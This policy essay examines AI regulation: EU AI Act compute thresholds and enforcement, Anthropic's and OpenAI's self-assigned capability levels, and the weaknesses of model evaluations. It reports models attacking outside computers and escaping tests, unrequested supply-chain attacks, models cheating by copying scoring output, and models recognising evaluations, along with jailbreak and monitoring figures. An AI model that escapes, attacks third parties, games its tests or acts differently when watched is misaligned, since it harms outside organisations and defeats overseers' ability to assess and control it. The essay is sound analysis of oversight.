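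The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but these trends give it reasons to move the figure in either direction. It could raise the figure to keep the class for the leaders, since so many developers now pass 10²⁵, or lower it to keep covering models as capable as GPT-4 was, since each operation now yields more ability. The choice depends on the purpose of the class. The threshold should fall as training gets more efficient if a model becomes dangerous once it can help someone make a pathogen, but it should rise with the compute used by the leaders if the greatest danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before. The Act's comparison with "the most advanced models" suggests raising it, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10²⁵. California's technology department has to review its own definition by 1 January 2027.

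Like Boine and Rolnick, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect some developers to stay under the threshold on purpose, and they add that the resulting models may be more error-prone than necessary. Bunching just under the threshold is less likely for AI models than it was for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia lost its Chinese customers if it went over the limit, whereas a developer who goes over 10²⁵ has more safety work to do but also a better product to sell. The 30 models above the threshold suggest that most leading developers accept the extra work. Bunching is more plausible among smaller companies whose models would only just exceed the threshold.

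### A first filter, or a crash test?

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this but reply that compute is only a first filter, used to pick out models whose abilities should then be examined. The AI Act's preamble supports this reading. Under Recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of ability and risk, and the Commission can complement them with individual decisions.

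A filter can make some errors if they are easy to correct. The developer of a weak model above the threshold only has to notify the Commission and argue against the classification. A strong model below the threshold is a bigger problem, since its developer has no duty to notify anyone and the Commission has to notice the model itself. DeepSeek-V3 shows that this can happen with a famous model, which the panel could hardly overlook, but it could more easily overlook a specialised model with few users. The threshold therefore works as a filter only if the Commission uses its power to designate models below it, which requires enough staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

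Google opposed sorting AI models into regulatory tiers. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, the company circulated *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. The draft plan had separate tiers for "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale". Google objected that the tiers overlapped and that nobody had explained how a less capable foundation model differed from a general-purpose system. It preferred to regulate general-purpose AI only where people used it for high-risk purposes.

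If there had to be an upper tier, Google wanted to base it on performance tests. It argued that more compute goes with more ability only if the design, training method and data stay the same, and in practice all three keep changing. It also pointed out that two models with identical compute can differ greatly in safety if only one developer checks its data and tests the result. As a comparison, it noted that regulators crash-test cars instead of assessing how the factory made them.

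Google was right about compute, as DeepSeek-V3 later showed. But crash tests work because an independent laboratory drives every car into the same barrier at the same speed. Google admitted that comparable tests for AI were not yet established, and in the same document it opposed requiring outside testing of models regardless of identified risk. Under its plan, developers would mostly have run the tests that determined how their own models were classed. Google also had an interest in fewer duties, though this does not make its technical points wrong.

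The final Act gave Google part of what it wanted. It has one upper class of models instead of two, and the formal test for that class is ability. Training compute above a set figure still creates a presumption that a model has that ability, which seems a sensible compromise while tests of ability are immature. The presumption would be easier to justify if the Commission used its power under the Act to replace or supplement the compute figure with benchmarks as they improve.

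### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities handle most other AI systems.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Other accounts give the date as 29 August, the day the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests. Mätzler reports that providers of models in the upper class were also asked about their extra duties.

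Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. If this account is right, these companies had apparently not met the duty to publish more than a year after it began, even though a summary is one of the easier things the Act requires. Some may still have had time, because the duty was delayed for older models. Arab48 notes that the recipients included Chinese companies and that a request does not prove a breach.

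The Commission's tone sharpened after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations' computers during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get their advanced models under control. He also warned that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or even recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Virkkunen later confirmed that the Commission had asked both companies for information about the attacks, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

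A recall would work quite well against a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can switch it off for European customers. It would do little about an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B, because people have already downloaded it and nobody can make them delete their copies.

The attacks also exposed a gap in the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market, and the models that broke out were in testing. Zhang argues that this exempts models from the rules at their most dangerous stage. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official has answered that the rules do not apply during tests but begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with the attack on the software platform Hugging Face.

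A court may reject that answer. The Act defines "placing on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission has a stronger case against a developer that already uses the model internally to provide a service to European customers, because its guidance treats that as placing the model on the market. A safer way to cover other unreleased models would be for legislators to name training itself as a trigger, as Illinois has begun to do. Developers already have to estimate their compute before a large training run, so the EU would not need a new way to identify those models.

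## Capability levels that AI developers assign to their own models

Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do. The largest AI developers therefore also class their models by ability, using tests they mostly run themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each publish a policy that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Each company writes its own policy, decides which level its models have reached, and can change the rules. In September 2026, OpenAI for the first time put a model in its highest class for cyberattacks, and released it with some abilities held back.

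### How the two companies define their levels

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, assigned each model an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and required stricter safeguards at higher levels. In October 2024 the company redefined the term to cover only the safeguards, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). "ASL-3" now means a set of protections that includes classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and measures against theft of the model. "Class IIIb" on a laser, by contrast, refers to the power of the beam and not to controls such as a key switch.

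AI developers set separate thresholds for different abilities. Anthropic's include two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and one for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

| Level | What the model can do | What the developer plans |
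|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | let a well-funded team develop a new kind of weapon without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need | protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of the model's behaviour |
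| OpenAI, High (cyber) | remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal | safeguards during development too |

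These definitions are more careful than Kahana's "exceeds human intelligence". For CB-2, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, trying to build a weapon that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. It compares what the team could do with the model to what the team could do with the best AI of 2023. But nobody can test this directly, because that would mean letting such a team build the weapon. Testers have to use substitutes, such as exam questions and harmless laboratory work, and judge how much they can infer from the results.

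At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who choose a model's class are also responsible for sales. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. If their case depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models pose anyway, they also need approval from the board and from a trust that oversees the company. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

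### GPT-6 Astra's route to the Critical level

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as High for cyberattacks. In August 2026, while still testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face during a cyber test. Astra was not involved, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives both events as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training.

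The developer paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and delayed a larger run for future versions until 28 August. It therefore restricted Astra's training before assigning the model a capability level. Acting early matters because the Critical level requires safeguards during development, but a developer can usually recognise a Critical model only by testing it, when much of the development is over.

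OpenAI classified its model Astra as Critical on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

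Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

The definition requires "many" hardened systems, but the announcement describes one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted the lower class could have argued that two systems are not "many". OpenAI instead chose the higher class, which delayed it by several weeks and limited what it could sell, so the classification is fairly believable despite the vague wording.

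OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its strongest cyber functions at first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on several layers of protection. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 different jailbreaks would still have an 83% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers outside the model catch some of the requests that Astra does not refuse.

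A separate monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised. It can also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a ChatGPT user may be asked to review the action, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. This built-in control is more convenient than a key switch on a laser because it runs on OpenAI's computers and customers cannot remove it. It would not work for a model that people can download.

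### Which version would the label describe?

Most of Astra's customers cannot use the abilities that put it in the Critical class. Anthropic uses product names to mark a similar division. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The company replaced both with version 5.2 in November.

Suppose the more restricted version refuses to write a working attack on a hospital's database, while the other version writes it for a vetted security firm hired by the hospital. A label based on what the underlying model can do would put both versions in the same class, so the buyer of the restricted one would read a warning about an ability that the product withholds. Labeling each product by its behavior would put them in different classes, but anyone who found a jailbreak or stole the model would get the higher class's abilities from a product with the lower class's label.

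The American laser rule lets built-in protection lower a product's class, but the EU's rules for AI models do not. Recording both the model's abilities and the product's behaviour would be better. Staff who guard the model against theft need to know what it can do without its classifiers, since a thief would not run them. A hospital using the model needs to know what its own version will do. Anthropic's terms already allow for this, because it uses thresholds to describe the model and AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe the protection.

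### One model, several scores

A laser's class depends on a measurement that another inspector can repeat, but tests of the same AI model can give very different results even when everyone involved is honest.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

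In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 70 hours. It solves four, fails three, and passes the other three by finding the scoring program and copying the expected output. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester leaves those three tasks out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Whether the model has a 70-hour horizon therefore depends on how the tester decides afterwards to score the cheating. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol could fall on either side of a 40-hour legal threshold.

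The right way to score a model that cheats on a test depends on the danger being assessed. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace a programmer should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about computer break-ins might see the model's ability to get into the scoring program as a bad sign.

A model's test scores also depend on the software around it. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, gave Astra 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's method of managing what the model keeps in view. The standard score is better for comparing companies, but the higher one seems more relevant to a danger class, for the same reason that American inspectors test a laser with every control at its strongest setting. The comparison is limited because a laser has a fixed number of controls, while somebody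 can always write better software for a model after the test.

Developers can also miss an ability by not trying hard enough to draw it out. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step (Anthropic 2026). The company thought the results were unlikely to be far too low, but outsiders had no way to check.

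A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one test and one real conversation chosen at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

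The study shows that models in 2025 could recognise tests often enough to behave better during them, though it does not show that they did. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, but a model could learn to recognise tests in training without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

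### Higher levels as a precaution

Both companies have sometimes chosen the higher class when test results were unclear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, though neither company had established that its model needed the higher class. If the higher class is wrong, the model refuses harmless requests from some customers, whereas a company that wrongly chooses the lower class may help someone build a weapon.

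"High" can mean that a model has the ability or that its developer could not show that it lacks it. Assigning the level in the second case is the opposite of what dishonest laser makers do, but it makes the class less informative. A regulator could not find out how many models can automate cyberattacks by counting those rated High. OpenAI handled this well with Astra by first announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level and later announcing that the model had reached it.

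Precaution is easier when the company has the next set of safeguards ready. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its then-current threshold for AI research. The company admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required. That is a reasonable compromise, but the formal class still depends on a judgement that the company itself considered too subjective.

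Some critics suspect that the warnings are advertising. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, sums up the industry's message as "It is so dangerous. We are so scared. Please regulate us." A high class makes a product sound powerful, much as a high intelligence level helps to sell a humanoid robot. But Astra's class also delayed its release and kept its strongest functions from most customers, which is a reason to doubt that the class was just advertising.

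### Rules rewritten by the company they bind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced this commitment with plans for the company and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

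At CB-2, for example, Anthropic recommends protections that make even well-funded attackers unlikely to steal or jailbreak a model. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more uses. It still promises to delay a model that crosses the threshold for AI research, but only in certain situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have such a model. Another is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will match them.

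Anthropic's reason for replacing its earlier promise is that the danger to society depends on all developers. If the careful ones stop while the others continue, the least careful determine how fast development moves, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is serious, but every developer can use it, and if each one waits for the others, nobody pauses. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy does require regular public risk reports, which the earlier promise did not.

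Anthropic also dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future levels because it found them too rigid. A developer should instead make a strong argument that its model is safe. The developer can adapt an argument to a new kind of attack, but a list is easier to inspect because an inspector can check each item, while two experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong.

The policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand. The company said that very few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users with a jailbreak. In July 2026 it narrowed the threshold for AI research. A model no longer crosses that threshold if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if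 progress would be far slower without AI's help.

Each change has a sensible explanation, and a policy for a technology this new has to change. The American government has also rewritten its chip thresholds repeatedly, but AI developers, unlike chipmakers such as Nvidia, write the thresholds that apply to them. California's SB 53 constrains developers somewhat. A large developer must publish and justify any material change to its safety framework within 30 days and can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. However, Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

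### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic considers its AI research threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. At double the rate, two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year multiplies a combined measure of computing and efficiency by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, which saw the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably had not.

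In a second study, METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that the test scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Because the interval includes values below and above 2, the data could not establish whether the rate had at least doubled.

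On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Acting on expectations is reasonable, since test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But the class now applies to the company's research as a whole, so no particular machine could carry the mark.

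Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted to improve security and the model's alignment with human intentions, and would extend the delay if progress was too slow.

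Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The blogger still believes a delay took place, because Anthropic had already described one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Because of that risk, the prospectus gave outsiders better evidence than the safety policy did.

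### What outsiders can check

Someone outside the company can repeat the tests. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task by tampering with software those targets relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

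OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. OpenAI planted tempting targets around very hard tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. The results do not strictly conflict, since the institute counted completed attacks, and a weaker model may try just as often and fail. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have been too reassured, which is a strong argument for outside testing.

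Evaluators can also work inside the company, where they see models before release and hear what staff think of them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's have begun work at Anthropic. They could check claims such as the one about the training delay, which no test of a finished model would reveal.

The independence of outside reviewers matters a great deal. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies give it access to their models and computing credits, which it also uses for its own research. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and lets the trust veto the choice of reviewer. The policy requires a full outside review when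 a model has crossed the threshold for AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review at other times, though that review may stay private.

Auditors, such as those Illinois requires, have a narrower job. Anthropic has also promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. Such an auditor would notice a missing risk report, but probably not that a model belonged one level higher, unless they also had the staff and access to repeat the tests.

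Amodei wants the law to go further by requiring testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and by blocking the training or release of models that reach certain levels without better safeguards. This would bring AI rules closer to those for European drones, whose makers need an independent body's approval for some classes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts this is enough, because he considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a model could be too dangerous to release even after an honest tester confirmed that the company had met every requirement for the model's class.

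Licensed testers would also need the right to publish what they find. Anthropic let METR see a great deal, but its redactions kept METR from passing on the forecasts for future models. Anthropic's November announcement rests largely on forecasts that the public cannot check.
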